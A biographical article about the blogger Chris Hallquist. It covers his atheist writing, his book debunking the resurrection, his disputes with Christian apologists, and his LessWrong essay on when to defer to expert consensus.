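# Chris Hallquist: atheism blogger, author and LessWrong writer

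## His career and the settings he wrote in

Chris Hallquist wrote about religion, reasoning and artificial intelligence, mostly online and for years under the name The Uncredible Hallq, a pun on the Incredible Hulk. He started among the atheist blogs of the 2000s, where he argued against miracles and against apologetics, the defence of religious belief by argument. His book, *UFOs, Ghosts, and a Rising God*, dates from that period. From around 2012 to 2014 he also posted on LessWrong, a public forum for essays on reasoning well and on the future of AI. His academic field was philosophy, and much of what he wrote in both places concerns the practical question of when to believe people whose claims you cannot check for yourself.

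### The atheist and skeptic blogs

The earliest firm date in his public career is 2007, when the Secular Web, an online library of atheist writing, published his long review of *Reasonable Faith*, an apologetics textbook by the philosopher William Lane Craig. The biographical note in the Secular Web's *Chris Hallquist* describes him as studying biochemistry and philosophy at the University of Wisconsin, Madison, keeping up his blog, The Uncredible Hallq, and working on a book about Christian apologetics. So the blog is older than the review, but it is unclear by how much.

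Atheists had been putting arguments online since the 1990s, and Internet Infidels, the group behind the Secular Web, was among the first. In the mid-2000s, bestsellers by Sam Harris, Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett brought in a much larger audience, and much of its discussion took place on blogs. Skeptics, who checked claims about ghosts, UFOs, psychics and astrology against the evidence, wrote alongside the atheists. The two groups shared readers and often writers, and the title of Hallquist's book refers to the subjects of both.

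A typical post answered an apologist's book or debate, and then the apologist, or somebody on the same side, replied on another blog. Much of this was academic philosophy relayed by bloggers, so a reader could follow a dispute for years without opening a journal. In 2012 Jeffery Jay Lowder, the founder of Internet Infidels, posted a summary of a technical paper by the philosopher Paul Draper, which considers the argument that the universe looks fine-tuned for life alongside the problem of suffering. The biologist Jerry Coyne responded on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *The best argument for God?* (2014). He had read both versions and chose to answer Lowder's because it was accurate and much easier to read.

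Hallquist's book, *UFOs, Ghosts, and a Rising God: Debunking the Resurrection of Jesus*, is presumably the one he was working on in 2007. It applies what investigators have learned about more recent upstart cults to the origins of Christianity. It is usually dated to 2008, which fits the note on the Secular Web, but the catalogue page for the free edition gives neither a year nor a publisher. The free edition was available by June 2013, when the Christian theologian Randal Rauser pointed readers to a download, with donations welcome, in *Chris Hallquist*, his blog's collection of posts about Hallquist. The donation page was at Patheos, where Hallquist moved his blog by then or soon afterwards.

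The licence on the free edition lets anyone copy and share the book, as long as they don't sell or alter it, and the Internet Archive holds copies in three formats. Unglue.it, a catalogue of freely licensed ebooks, has counted 1,831 downloads through its own links. That figure excludes printed copies and downloads made directly from the Archive, so the readership is at least that large and probably much larger.

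### Notre Dame and after

At some point after Wisconsin, Hallquist was at the University of Notre Dame, in Indiana. He mentions this in a LessWrong essay, *Trusting Expert Consensus*, without giving years or a degree. He notes there that the philosophy department had the top rating in the world for philosophy of religion, the branch that deals with arguments about God. He had spent his undergraduate years blogging about those arguments.

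He seems to have come away unimpressed. He recalls that one of the department's philosophers of religion had the job of taking religious graduate students aside and telling them to specialise in something else, or they would not find work. He took this as a sign that other philosophers thought little of the specialty. His experience in philosophy also led him to think that most philosophers "don't have very good reasons for their philosophical opinions", and that suspending judgement was the right answer more often than they would admit. He was explaining why he distrusts the field, and one anecdote about career advice is thin evidence about it. But these impressions help explain his later writing, in which he relies on surveys of what experts believe and is selective about which experts count.

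Hallquist had left academia by the time he wrote the essay, where he calls philosophy his field only to the extent that "someone who's left academia" can claim one. In the essay, he expects a book by the historian Richard Carrier, who doubts that Jesus existed, to appear "early next year". Carrier's book came out in 2014, so the essay dates from 2013 and Hallquist left academia no later than that.

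### Patheos

Patheos is a commercial website that hosts blogs about religion and sorts them into channels by tradition, including separate channels for Catholics, evangelicals and atheists. Atheists and believers who wrote there read each other's work. Lowder was on the site by 2012, and Hallquist by September 2013, since a post of his from that month had a Patheos address.

That post concerned a contest called the Ideological Turing Test. The economist Bryan Caplan had proposed the idea that people understand an opposing view if they can write as its supporters do, well enough to fool those supporters. In the 2013 contest on Patheos, Hallquist wrote one entry as an atheist and another as a Christian. According to a summary on Patheos, he aimed for the tone of a liberal Christian in the second and did not try to steelman the position (restate it in its strongest form). In or shortly before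 June 2013, he had contributed to "Why they don't believe", a series in which Rauser invited atheists to explain their unbelief. His account opens, "I was raised in a liberal Christian family." Unlike many atheist writers, he had therefore not left a fundamentalist church, although Rauser would soon accuse him of thinking in fundamentalist categories.

He was also drafting a second book on the blog, chapter by chapter, under the working title *Angry Atheists?: Why the Backlash Against Popular Atheism Is Silly*. In Patheos' *The theologians Chris Hallquist doesn't believe in*, a Christian blogger on the site responded to the second chapter with something closer to an editor's notes than to a rebuttal, and asked readers not to go to Hallquist's blog to debate a work in progress. The blogger thought Hallquist had assumed, without arguing for it, that theology has no real experts to consult,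 and added that how a novice is supposed to recognise an adept was an interesting question in itself. *Trusting Expert Consensus* is about that question, but the blogger's note is undated, so it is impossible to say whether it had anything to do with the essay.

Relations with Rauser were rougher. Rauser posted each guest's short essay for "Why they don't believe" and then commented on it, a format that invited argument, as Lowder describes in Secular Frontier's *My Guest Post on Randal Rauser's Blog* (2013). Hallquist replied to the comments on his own entry, Rauser replied in turn, and by mid-September the podcast *Reasonable Doubts* had invited them to debate whether belief in God is irrational. They scripted and recorded their sections separately at home over the last months of 2013, with at least a week for each turn. Freethought Blogs' *RD Extra* (2014) released the edited debate on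 18 January 2014.

### What is left of the blog

Most of Hallquist's career has to be pieced together from other people's pages. In 2025, the apologetics site Tektonics added a note to its entry on him that his Patheos blog had been deleted. The site's author, J. P. Holding, had quarrelled with Hallquist and declared him unworthy of further reply. Holding is a hostile source on the quality of Hallquist's work, but he had no obvious reason to invent the deletion.

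The posts survive only in what others copied and what web archives captured. Rauser's file preserves several titles, including "Philosophy of religion is mostly not taken seriously in mainstream philosophy". The substance of that post survives because Hallquist makes the same case on LessWrong. Holding reproduced a paragraph on the history of apologetics to refute it, and the Christian blogger at Patheos quoted three paragraphs of the draft chapter.

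Such a record is skewed because the people who quote a polemicist are mostly people he has annoyed, and they pick the lines that annoyed them. *Chris Hallquist fundamentalism and prejudice against Christian apologists* (Rauser, 2013) quotes Hallquist's answer to the charge that he had called apologists in general ignorant or dishonest. Hallquist denies saying this of every apologist, then, after an ellipsis, says it is generally true of the work that now dominates apologetics. The omitted text might have softened the claim or sharpened it. The quotations are probably good evidence of what Hallquist wrote, but weaker evidence of how he qualified it.

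His other work has lasted better. The 2007 review is still on the Secular Web, the book is at the Internet Archive, and his essays are still on LessWrong. His LessWrong period is therefore much easier to study than the blogging he became known for.

### LessWrong and MIRI

LessWrong began in 2009 as a home for the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who had spent several years explaining probability theory and the psychology of error to a general audience. Anyone could register and post, and readers voted each post up or down. A December 2012 listing on GreaterWrong (2012), an alternative front end for the forum, gives a fair idea of the range of posts. Yudkowsky's post on standard and nonstandard numbers, a topic in mathematical logic, had 82 points, and Wei Dai's "Beware Selective Nihilism" had 63. Another post linked to a piece on what felt wrong with the state of philosophy,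 and there were notices for meetups in Vancouver and Buffalo. Readers did not always welcome futuristic subjects, and a post called "Singularity the hard way" stood at minus 15.

The people who gathered around the forum, its related blogs and its meetups became known as the rationalist community. Hallquist took part in person as well as in writing. One of his posts, on the ethics of lying, begins with a meetup a few days earlier where the group had played Resistance, a party game that depends on bluffing.

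The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had close ties to the forum. Yudkowsky helped found it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and it took its present name in 2013. In these years its researchers worked mainly on mathematical problems, such as how a machine could reason reliably about its own reasoning, hoping to solve them before anyone built a system more capable than its makers. MIRI relied on donations and found many of its supporters through LessWrong. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, had previously run an atheist blog called *Common Sense Atheism*. Muehlhauser had called philosophy a "diseased discipline" and listed its symptoms. Hallquist replies in *Trusting Expert Consensus* that outsiders don't need to look for the symptoms, because the lack of a strong majority view among philosophers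 is warning enough. He calls Muehlhauser just "Luke", which suggests he expected his readers to know him.

Many people evidently came to LessWrong from the atheist community, and Hallquist's posts suggest why. He could take unbelief for granted on LessWrong. In one post, he argues that the opinions of Christian scholars tell us little about the resurrection, then remarks that he probably has not said anything "that would surprise the average member of LessWrong" and moves on to a harder question. In another, he groups together "the atheist/skeptic/rationalist communities" and considers the complaint that they are self-congratulatory. He says he used to dismiss it as a refusal to admit that rejecting religion or astrology was any more rational than accepting them. Someone who sees atheism as a correct conclusion of good reasoning has an obvious motive to ask what good reasoning is and what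 other questions it might settle.

LessWrong had a more demanding idea of rationality than was common on atheist blogs. By the definition it later adopted, "rational" describes a way of thinking that tends to produce true beliefs and the best actions. A person can therefore be right about God and still have reasoned badly, which is an uncomfortable thought for a movement that had treated atheism itself as a sign of rationality.

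Ideas also passed from LessWrong to blogs about religion. The Christian blogger who commented on Hallquist's chapter wondered whether his point was that no theology "pays rent". The phrase comes from one of Yudkowsky's best-known essays, in which he argues that a belief should predict something to be worth keeping. The Patheos summary of Hallquist's contest entry used "steelman", another LessWrong term, without explaining it.

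His own posts on the forum soon moved away from religion. He wrote about what money cannot buy, and about how to raise funds for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations and effort do the most good. Users had also been discussing changes to the site, such as dividing it into topic sections, but there were too few programmers to make them. Hallquist, a former philosophy student who had by then taken up programming, offered his own hours in one post, writing, "I'd like to volunteer mine."

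## The case against miracles and Christian apologetics

In *UFOs, Ghosts, and a Rising God*, Hallquist approaches the resurrection of Jesus roughly as an investigator approaches a haunted house. According to the book's blurb, people too often put the origins of Christianity beyond rational analysis. Two reviewers give the fullest accounts of his argument. The philosopher Russell Blackford recommended the book in *Chris Hallquist debunks the resurrection* (Metamagician3000, 2010), and a reviewer at Triablogue, a Christian blog, attacked Hallquist's research in July 2013. Neither sets out the argument in steps, so the order here is a reconstruction from their accounts.

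### From abductions to the empty tomb

Hallquist's sixth chapter uses the stories of people who say that aliens abducted them to challenge the assumption that honest eyewitnesses are reliable. A common explanation for these stories is sleep paralysis, in which a person wakes unable to move and often senses an intruder in the room. Even the Triablogue reviewer accepts a link between abductions and "Old Hag syndrome", a folk name for sleep paralysis, but prefers an occult explanation. Hallquist made the point more generally in a blog passage that Jeffery Jay Lowder copied into Secular Frontier's *Chris Hallquist vs. William Lane Craig on Dishonesty* (2012), writing that hallucinations and false memories "seem to be an important source of religious and paranormal beliefs".

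Other cases involve fraud, where witnesses can be sincere because they have been fooled. Hallquist discusses the Amityville Horror, a reported haunting on Long Island that Blackford calls a hoax, and the faith healer Peter Popoff. The magician James Randi, one of Hallquist's sources, showed in 1986 that Popoff's wife was radioing him details about his audience.

Hallquist then turns to the gospels, arguing that if amazing stories spread today, when reporters and sceptics can check them, they should have spread more easily in first-century Palestine, where hardly anyone could. He concludes that the resurrection is a legend that grew up among Jesus' early followers. He also thinks we have no good reason to believe there was ever an empty tomb, so he doesn't need to look for a natural explanation, such as a stolen body, as many sceptics do. According to Blackford, he accepts that Jesus was a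 real apocalyptic preacher, perhaps executed by the Romans, but thinks we will probably never know much about him in detail.

### What the book takes from Hume

The rule for weighing this evidence comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. J. P. Holding of Tektonics describes Hallquist's book as partly an attempt to revive Hume. Blackford says that much of its discussion of modern apologetics concerns debates involving Antony Flew, who defended a version of Hume's argument in the twentieth century.

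The odds that a miracle happened, given a report of it, equal the odds before the report, multiplied by the chance of such a report if the miracle happened and divided by the chance of such a report if it didn't. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds beforehand are one in a billion, a real miracle would certainly produce the report, and a report like this arises without a miracle one time in a thousand. The odds afterwards are about one in a million. If the UFO and ghost cases show that such reports arise without a miracle one time in a hundred, the odds fall to one in ten million.

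A common objection to Hume is that he begs the question by assuming that miracles can't happen. David Heddle, a Christian scientist, raised it in the comments on Blackford's review. He added that Hallquist had reversed the burden of proof, since only documents exposing a fraud by the Biblical writers could count against the resurrection. Other commenters correctly replied that Hume compares two probabilities and doesn't set either to zero, and that Hallquist was examining the evidence that apologists themselves put forward. His first objection does work against one commenter, who had said that science shows the resurrection to be impossible, but Hallquist didn't argue that.

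### The levitating medium

Hallquist's own reasoning survives for only one example, Daniel Dunglas Home, a Victorian medium with a following among aristocrats and scientists. Hallquist writes that we have much better sources for Home's "almost certainly fraudulent" feat than for Jesus's, and calls this "an excellent reason to reject the latter". The feat was probably Home's most famous levitation, since Blackford lists levitation among the book's subjects. In London in December 1868, three men, two of them heirs to earldoms, reported that Home had floated out of one upstairs window and in through another.

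The witnesses to Home's reported flight are known by name, and one of them printed an account within a couple of years, yet hardly anyone believes that Home flew. The earliest gospel, Mark, dates from about AD 70, roughly forty years after the crucifixion. Matthew and Luke drew largely on Mark, and all three are anonymous. If the testimony for Home's flight isn't enough, this weaker testimony shouldn't be enough for the miracles in the gospels. Hume had argued similarly from reported cures at the tomb of a Paris clergyman, which he thought unusually well attested but expected his readers to reject.

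The Triablogue reviewer answers that the comparison backfires because researchers such as the philosopher Stephen Braude don't consider Home a fraud. That objection works only for readers who agree with Braude, and a Christian who does has to accept that séance mediums can work wonders too. A different weakness is that Home was a performer with every reason to trick his guests, and nothing similar is known of the people who first said that Jesus had risen. Home's case shows that good testimony can be worthless, but it doesn't explain how the testimony about Jesus arose. Hallquist has to rely on legend and honest error to explain that.

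### Are the resurrection reports different in kind?

The best reply to Hallquist is that Jesus's miracles are different, and Christians have given several reasons. The Triablogue reviewer says that we shouldn't expect Kathryn Kuhlman, another healer in the book, to do what God incarnate could do, so we can't learn anything about Jesus from her failures, and Hallquist is "comparing the incomparable". This is a claim about the odds of a miracle before we look at the historical evidence. People who already believe in a God with a reason to raise Jesus from the dead will start with much better odds than one in a billion, and no number of false UFO reports can show that they are wrong to do so. But then the case for the resurrection depends mostly on the arguments for God, which have to succeed before the historical argument can begin.

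Stephen T. Davis, a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, argues that the usual conditions for hallucination were missing: the disciples had taken no drugs and were not hysterical, starved or short of sleep. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Davis relies on the absence of these conditions from texts that believers wrote decades later. Sleep paralysis also affects healthy, sober people, and a legend can grow without anyone hallucinating.

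The analogy is weakest for appearances to groups. People usually report abductions as private experiences, whereas in the gospels Jesus appears to several disciples together. Those scenes might be legendary, but Paul, writing in the 50s, lists appearances that include one to more than five hundred people and one to himself. That leaves about twenty years for a legend to develop, and Paul's own experience can't be a legend in the same sense. Hallquist's theory therefore explains the empty tomb, which Paul doesn't mention, better than it explains Paul's account.

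He could have chosen closer comparisons. Blackford mentions the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie, whom Rastafarians turned into a divine figure while he was alive and anyone could look up the facts. Internet Infidels' *Lawyer Evaluates Supernatural Evidence* compares the resurrection with Mormonism, among other cases. Eleven men signed statements that they had seen the golden plates from which Joseph Smith said he had translated the Book of Mormon. Most Christians reject this testimony, though it comes from a group of named people.

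William Lane Craig raised another difficulty when he said that the work of Dale Allison, a New Testament scholar who also draws parallels with UFO sightings, reminded him of UFO literature, which mixes the serious with the ridiculous. Lowder takes him to mean that each report should be judged on its own merits. It should, but one also needs to know how often reports of that type turn out to be false. The comparison cases are meant to show this, and they can do so only if those reports really are false. In *The Flying Saucer and the Quest*, Jeffrey Kripal describes a growing national controversy over whether UFOs are real, and readers who think the question is open will find the analogy less persuasive than Hallquist intended.

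The analogy is enough to show that sincere reports alone can't establish that a miracle happened, but it is much less useful for working out what Peter or Paul experienced.

### What reviewers made of the book

Blackford thought the book was the most focused and definitive case against the resurrection that readers would find. His one complaint was that Hallquist misspells Flew's first name throughout. The Triablogue reviewer thought that Hallquist picked easy targets, such as the popular writers Josh McDowell and Lee Strobel, and trusted sceptical sources uncritically. The first charge is only partly fair, since Blackford says that the book also answers Craig and Gary Habermas, another leading defender of the resurrection. The reviewer did catch a mistake, though. Hallquist had suggested that if the Book of Acts was written in the 70s or 80s, witnesses might not have lived that long, given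 low life expectancy in the ancient world. But infant deaths pull that average down, and people who survived childhood often lived to be old.

Holding was harsher at Tektonics, calling Hallquist a shallow researcher and the book a haphazard mixture of revived arguments from Hume, outlandish and easily refuted apologetic claims, slogans about the gospels, and UFO stories. He also said it contained nothing for him to refute specifically. Holding is an opponent of Hallquist's position, and his dismissal doesn't engage with the analogy.

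In the same entry, Holding criticised a blog post in which Hallquist said that modern apologetics, with its stress on historical scholarship, hardly existed before the Enlightenment. Hallquist thought second-century apologists were trying to reconcile Christianity with Greek philosophy. Holding's consultant, Matt Paulson, pointed out that Justin Martyr also wrote a dialogue with a Jew. That counts against Hallquist's description of the early writers. But Paulson also said that apologists took up new questions when critics raised them, which fits Hallquist's view that the historical emphasis came late.

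### Do apologists argue honestly?

Besides arguing that apologists were wrong, Hallquist in 2012 accused Craig of habitually lying about opponents and being an untrustworthy guide to expert opinion, the facts and other people's views. Lowder, also an atheist, summarized the charges, got Hallquist to accept the summary, and examined eight examples. Lowder said that proving a lie requires showing that the statement was false and that the speaker knew it was false and meant to deceive. He found that none of the eight examples met this test.

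One example concerns the kalam cosmological argument, which holds that whatever begins to exist has a cause, the universe began to exist, and so the universe has a cause. Craig said that Daniel Dennett had caricatured its first premise. Hallquist replied that Dennett was discussing a cruder argument, and Lowder agreed with him. But Craig might honestly have assumed that any discussion of cosmological arguments was about his own. Another example comes from Craig's debate with Sam Harris on whether morality requires God, held at Notre Dame on 7 April 2011, according to First Things' *Something Odd about the Founder of Project Reason* (2011). Harris said that people who base morality on God's commands can only tell a jihadist that he has the wrong god. Craig answered that this was Harris's own retort. Hallquist accused Craig of making this up, but admitted that it wasn't clear Craig had lied.

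Hallquist also accused Craig of a "big lie" for describing the burial of Jesus, the empty tomb, the appearances and the origin of the Christian faith as established facts, arguing that none of them can be proved. Lowder replied that a mistake about the evidence isn't a lie. Hallquist's weakest example came from Craig's debate with Richard Carrier. He said Craig had dishonestly dismissed the reliability of the New Testament as irrelevant, but left out Craig's statement that he and Carrier had agreed not to debate it.

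Lowder was right about lying, but in three of his four headings Hallquist claims only that Craig can't be trusted to be accurate. Someone can be unreliable without meaning to deceive, and the Dennett example is some evidence that Craig is unreliable. Hallquist weakened this more modest case by using the words "lie" and "dishonest" so freely. A blogger at AIGBusted (2012) defended the stronger charge by arguing that at some point it becomes unreasonable to keep giving someone the benefit of the doubt. A pattern of errors can be evidence of lying even when no single error is, but only if each error is real, and several of those Hallquist alleges aren't clearly errors.

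In 2013 the quarrel widened to apologists in general. Hallquist asked whether Rauser would object to calling young-earth creationists generally ignorant or dishonest. Rauser said he would call them generally wrong, because honest people might know the evidence well and still draw a badly mistaken conclusion. Hallquist thought some errors were so plain that nobody both informed and honest could make them. Rauser also objected that three names (McDowell, Craig and Alvin Plantinga) couldn't support a claim about apologists in general. He then used the same method to "prove" that atheist apologists were ignorant or dishonest, with Hallquist as one of the examples.

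Hallquist protested that he had far less stature among atheists than his targets had among Christians. In Secular Frontier's *On Generalizing about the Other Side’s Dishonesty and Ignorance*, Lowder granted that McDowell and Craig were representative, so proving the charge against them would do much to support Hallquist's case. But he thought Rauser had won the exchange, and predicted that any defence Hallquist offered for atheists would also weaken his case against Christians.

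### Liberal Christians and older theologians

Hallquist also criticized liberal Christians, who could say that his other arguments didn't concern them. His post survives mainly through a reply on Patheos by the New Testament scholar James McGrath, *The Uncredible Hallq on Liberal Christianity*. Hallquist argued that fundamentalists sometimes admit to having misread the Bible, contrary to the common criticism that they treat their own reading as infallible. He suggested that liberals blame the readers because blaming the Bible itself would be "embarrassing to Christians of every stripe".

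McGrath replied that a few exceptions don't overturn a generalisation. This point is awkward for Hallquist, who relied on it himself when he defended his remarks about apologists. McGrath added that liberal Christians had pioneered the critical study that exposed the Bible's errors, and that atheists had learned of the errors from them. This answers the claim that liberals are embarrassed by a fallible Bible, but leaves open whether a book with such errors still deserves religious authority, a question Hallquist presumably wanted liberals to face.

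Leah Libresco, a Catholic blogger, sent Hallquist notes on his draft chapter. Her second post, Patheos' *Hey, Hallquist, want to give me a one-sentence long early Christmas present?* (2012), appeared on 29 November, a day after the first. By then Hallquist had explained himself in a comment, and she accepted that she had misunderstood how large a claim he was making. A narrower dispute remained about Augustine and Thomas Aquinas. Hallquist cited them as believers in an inerrant Bible to show that atheists can't dismiss the doctrine as a recent fundamentalist invention. He added that inerrancy isn't literalism, since even young-earth creationists read some passages figuratively.

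Libresco agreed with all of this. She asked only for a sentence on the four kinds of meaning that medieval interpreters found in scripture (literal, allegorical, moral and concerned with the life to come), so that readers wouldn't mistake Aquinas for a modern creationist. Her request matters to the argument because a theologian with a developed theory of figurative meaning can call the Bible inerrant without accepting everything a modern creationist does. But Augustine, who doubted that the days of creation were ordinary days, still thought the world was less than six thousand years old. An atheist who wants to answer Christianity as a whole would have to address both views, and Hallquist's draft used Augustine mainly as evidence that inerrancy is an old doctrine.

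### Is belief in God irrational?

The recorded debate with Rauser was about theism as a whole. Much of it concerned the problem of evil, or whether a perfectly good and all-powerful God could allow suffering such as that of a girl in Michigan who died after being raped and beaten. Hallquist also used an argument that Stephen Law had put to Craig. It holds that most people would reject an all-powerful, perfectly evil creator because the world contains so much good, and that they should therefore reject a perfectly good one because the world contains so much evil.

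Rauser objected that an evil being couldn't be God by the definition the two had agreed on, which is true but doesn't answer the comparison. He gave a better reply in a follow-up post that listeners quoted at Freethought Blogs. He argued that many Christians believe because of several arguments together, including those from the origin of the universe, miracles and religious experience, so Hallquist would have to show that evil outweighs them all. Rauser also asked why anyone should trust our sense of good and evil if evolution had shaped it only for survival. One listener answered that the problem of evil tests whether the theist's own beliefs are consistent, so the atheist doesn't need an independent theory of morality.

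The two also disagreed about what Hallquist had to prove. Rauser thought the topic reflected "an extreme fringe view" and pointed to distinguished philosophers who believe in God. He argued that rationality depends on what a person knows, and took Hallquist to be calling every believer irrational. Several listeners who commented called this a distortion, though an atheist podcast doesn't draw a neutral audience.

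Some atheists thought Hallquist had lost, including John Loftus, a former apologist. Loftus published his correspondence with Hallquist in *Further Discussion On the Hallquist vs Rauser Debate* (2014) on Debunking Christianity. Hallquist explained there that a false belief can be rational if your evidence supports it, but "believing something that's probably false given your evidence *is* irrational". He gave up the universal claim that Rauser was attacking when he admitted that it was hard to rule out theism being rational for some people, such as those whose religious leaders had misled them about evolution or Biblical scholarship.

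Loftus thought that Rauser was rational given his background knowledge and biases, as a flat-earther might be. He thought Hallquist should have attacked faith itself as a leap beyond the probabilities. Hallquist replied that beliefs produced by cognitive biases are a textbook case of irrational beliefs, and that people can also reason well from premises they had no good reason to accept.

Hallquist and Rauser therefore agreed that rationality depends on a person's evidence, but disagreed about how much a believer is responsible for noticing. Hallquist thought that the best objections to theism were fairly obvious, and that it was irrational to cling to arguments one would dismiss if another religion used them. Rauser thought that informed people could weigh the same objections and still reasonably believe. Notre Dame's *Is It Rational to be a Christian?* (2018), an introduction to Plantinga's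 work, asks a related question about whether anyone can show that Christian belief is irrational without also showing that it is false. By Hallquist's standard the answer is yes, because a belief can be improbable on someone's evidence and still be true. But he would have to argue from the particular believer's evidence, which a debate about believers in general gave him little chance to do.

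## Trusting experts and criticising the rationalists

Hallquist's disputes with apologists repeatedly raised the question of whose opinion should count. William Lane Craig appealed to Biblical scholars, and Rauser to distinguished philosophers who believe in God. Hallquist developed a general answer in *Trusting Expert Consensus* after reading *The Myth of the Rational Voter* by the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan argues there that voters' views differ systematically from those of economists, and that the voters are usually wrong where they differ. He holds that experts deserve the benefit of the doubt, so anyone who rejects their consensus has to make the case against it. Hallquist thinks that how much to defer to experts should depend on how many of them agree.

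### How large a majority?

Hallquist thinks a non-expert should almost always accept the experts' view if fewer than about 4% of them dissent, whatever other evidence the non-expert seems to have. He takes the cut-off from "Lizardman's Constant", the blogger Scott Alexander's name for the share of people who will agree to anything in a poll, even that lizard people run the world. A smaller but still strong majority is strong evidence too, though other evidence is more likely to outweigh it. Someone who knows little about a debate should generally go along with a majority of 70% or more. When the experts have only a bare majority view, or none, their opinions are much weaker evidence. Suspending judgement may then be right, but Hallquist thinks outsiders often needn't hesitate to make up their own minds.

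He applies these rules to surveys from several fields. The philosophers' answers come from the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers organised.

| Claim | Who answered | Share who agree |
|---|---|---|
| The mainstream account of what causes global warming | Climatologists who publish most on it | 97–98% |
| Human-caused warming is occurring | Members of two American societies, for meteorology and geophysics | 84% |
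| A world exists outside our minds and we can know about it | Philosophers | 81.6% |
| Atheism | Philosophers | 72.8% |
| Tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general welfare | Economists, in 2000 | 72.5%, and another 20.1% with provisos |
| Atheism | Philosophers of religion | 19.1% (72.3% are theists) |

In climate science, the level of agreement depends on whom one counts. A well-informed outsider might reject a view held by 84% of those counted, but not one held by 97%. Hallquist puts global warming in the same class as evolution. A commenter replied that most of the resistance on LessWrong concerned other matters, such as whether to trust the models' forecasts and what to do about emissions. That is a fair caution about using such figures, because agreement that people have warmed the planet doesn't settle how much warmer it will get.

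The rule for strong majorities is looser than it looks, because Hallquist thinks an informed layman can have good reasons to reject a majority of 70 to 75%. Caplan himself rejects the common view among economists that voters are rational, and Hallquist, who is not an economist, readily sides with him. But most people who reject a consensus think they are informed, and Hallquist offers them no way to check whether they are.

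He had at first taken the philosophers' answers as proof of how little philosophers agree on. Nearly a fifth of them wouldn't endorse the view that we can know about tables and rocks outside our minds, and most of the survey's thirty questions had no majority answer. Caplan's book changed his mind by making him notice that economists agree about trade roughly as much as philosophers agree about God. He concluded that atheists shouldn't be shy about citing philosophers. He thinks the atheist majority puts a strong burden of proof on the theist, though it doesn't prove atheism.

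When Bourget and Chalmers ran the survey again in 2020, about 67% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism and about 19% towards theism. The figure for atheism is just under the level at which Hallquist would have a novice defer. The new survey covered a wider range of departments, so the drop doesn't show that philosophers had changed their minds, but a cut-off near 70% is a weak basis for an argument.

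One commenter thought Hallquist was unfair to philosophers, since the organisers had picked hard questions and physicists would also split over their own unsolved problems. The commenter reckoned that agreement on the easier questions reached 95% once you removed the theists, who would presumably give whatever answers theism requires. Hallquist looked up the correlations. About 22% of the theists thought the mind was physical, and only half believed in the kind of free will that is incompatible with determinism, so they didn't vote as a bloc. The commenter conceded the assumption was wrong.

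### Opinions anyone could have predicted

Hallquist would discount an expert majority of any size if you could have predicted the experts' opinions from facts unrelated to whether they are right. For example, Muslim scholars tend to think well of Islam, and outsiders don't treat this as evidence for Islam.

Suppose, for example, that you put the odds that God exists at 1 to 4, or 20%, and then learn that most philosophers of religion are theists. As with reports of miracles, how much this should change the odds depends on how much likelier a theist majority is if God exists than if God doesn't. If people enter the field because they already believe, a theist majority is likely either way. If the chance is 95% in both cases, the odds stay at 1 to 4. Now suppose that believers and unbelievers entered in equal numbers and followed the arguments, so that a theist majority had a 60% chance if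 God exists and a 20% chance otherwise. The odds would then triple to 3 to 4, or about 43%.

Hallquist says that a predictable opinion gives you "no information", which is right only if the prediction was nearly certain. Usually a group's background only makes an opinion more likely, so the opinion is still weak evidence. He also warns against misusing the rule. Conservative Christians can always find an unflattering explanation for a liberal scholar's opinion, but Hallquist doubts they could have predicted it beforehand. This restriction is sensible but hard to apply to oneself, since most opinions look predictable once you know them.

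Some theist bloggers had taken the 72.3% figure as vindication, reasoning that philosophers of religion know the arguments about God best. Hallquist answers that most philosophers of religion were religious before they took up philosophy, and entered the specialty to defend or develop their beliefs. Atheists have little reason to join a field that other philosophers look down on, as he had learned at Notre Dame. Some atheists also leave, such as the philosopher Keith Parsons, who gave up the subject because he could no longer present the case for theism to a class as a respectable position, according to The Immanent Frame's *Adieu to philosophy of religion?* Departures like his raise the share of theists in the field without any improvement in the arguments for God.

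De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, surveyed philosophers of religion about influences such as upbringing and education, and treated the origins of their beliefs separately from what those origins imply. A philosopher who grew up Christian may still have a good argument. Hallquist's rule only bars outsiders from judging that argument by how many people accept it.

He thinks theists can't dismiss the atheist majority among philosophers in the same way. Academics are less religious than the public, but he cites a study in which only about 10% of them were atheists. Even in psychology, the most atheistic discipline it covered, the figure was only 50%. Philosophers are well above that, but this shows only that they are unusual. Hallquist has no figures on what they believed before they took up philosophy, which is what he asks about philosophers of religion. If young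 atheists are drawn to philosophy, then by his rule, their majority should be discounted too.

Hallquist later returned on his blog to the low standing of philosophy of religion. Rauser (2014), in *The philosophy fashionistas or sitting at the adult table*, granted that many secular philosophers are hostile to the field, but called this a fashion. He pointed out that philosophers had been widely sceptical of metaphysics sixty years earlier. The example is a good one, but it counts against trusting any majority of philosophers, and Rauser had relied on mainstream opinion himself. When explaining his reservation about their debate topic, he had likened the claim that theism is irrational to fringe views on climate change and on who wrote Shakespeare. That argument was stronger, because a philosopher can be an atheist and still think theists are rational. The 72.8% figure therefore doesn't show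 that most philosophers shared Hallquist's position in the debate.

### Counting the scholars who doubt that Jesus existed

Biblical scholars are overwhelmingly Christians and Jews, so Hallquist gives their majority view little weight when it favours traditional Christianity. On whether there was a historical Jesus, he looks mainly to the unbelievers in the field. There was no survey of them, so he estimated their views from the remarks of two other scholars.

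Jacques Berlinerblau, an atheist Biblical scholar, had guessed that a typical meeting of a thousand members of the Society of Biblical Literature would include a couple of dozen atheists. Richard Carrier had listed six scholars, including himself, who doubted that Jesus existed or thought the question open. Six out of twenty-four is a quarter, so Hallquist guesses that "probably at least 75%" of non-religious specialists are at least fairly confident that Jesus existed. He calls this strong but not overwhelming support, and advises non-experts to assume that Jesus probably existed.

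He admits that he doesn't know whether Berlinerblau meant to include agnostics, and that some of Carrier's six are hard to classify. Thomas Brodie, for example, had doubted since the 1970s that Jesus existed but had only recently said so, and others may still be keeping quiet.

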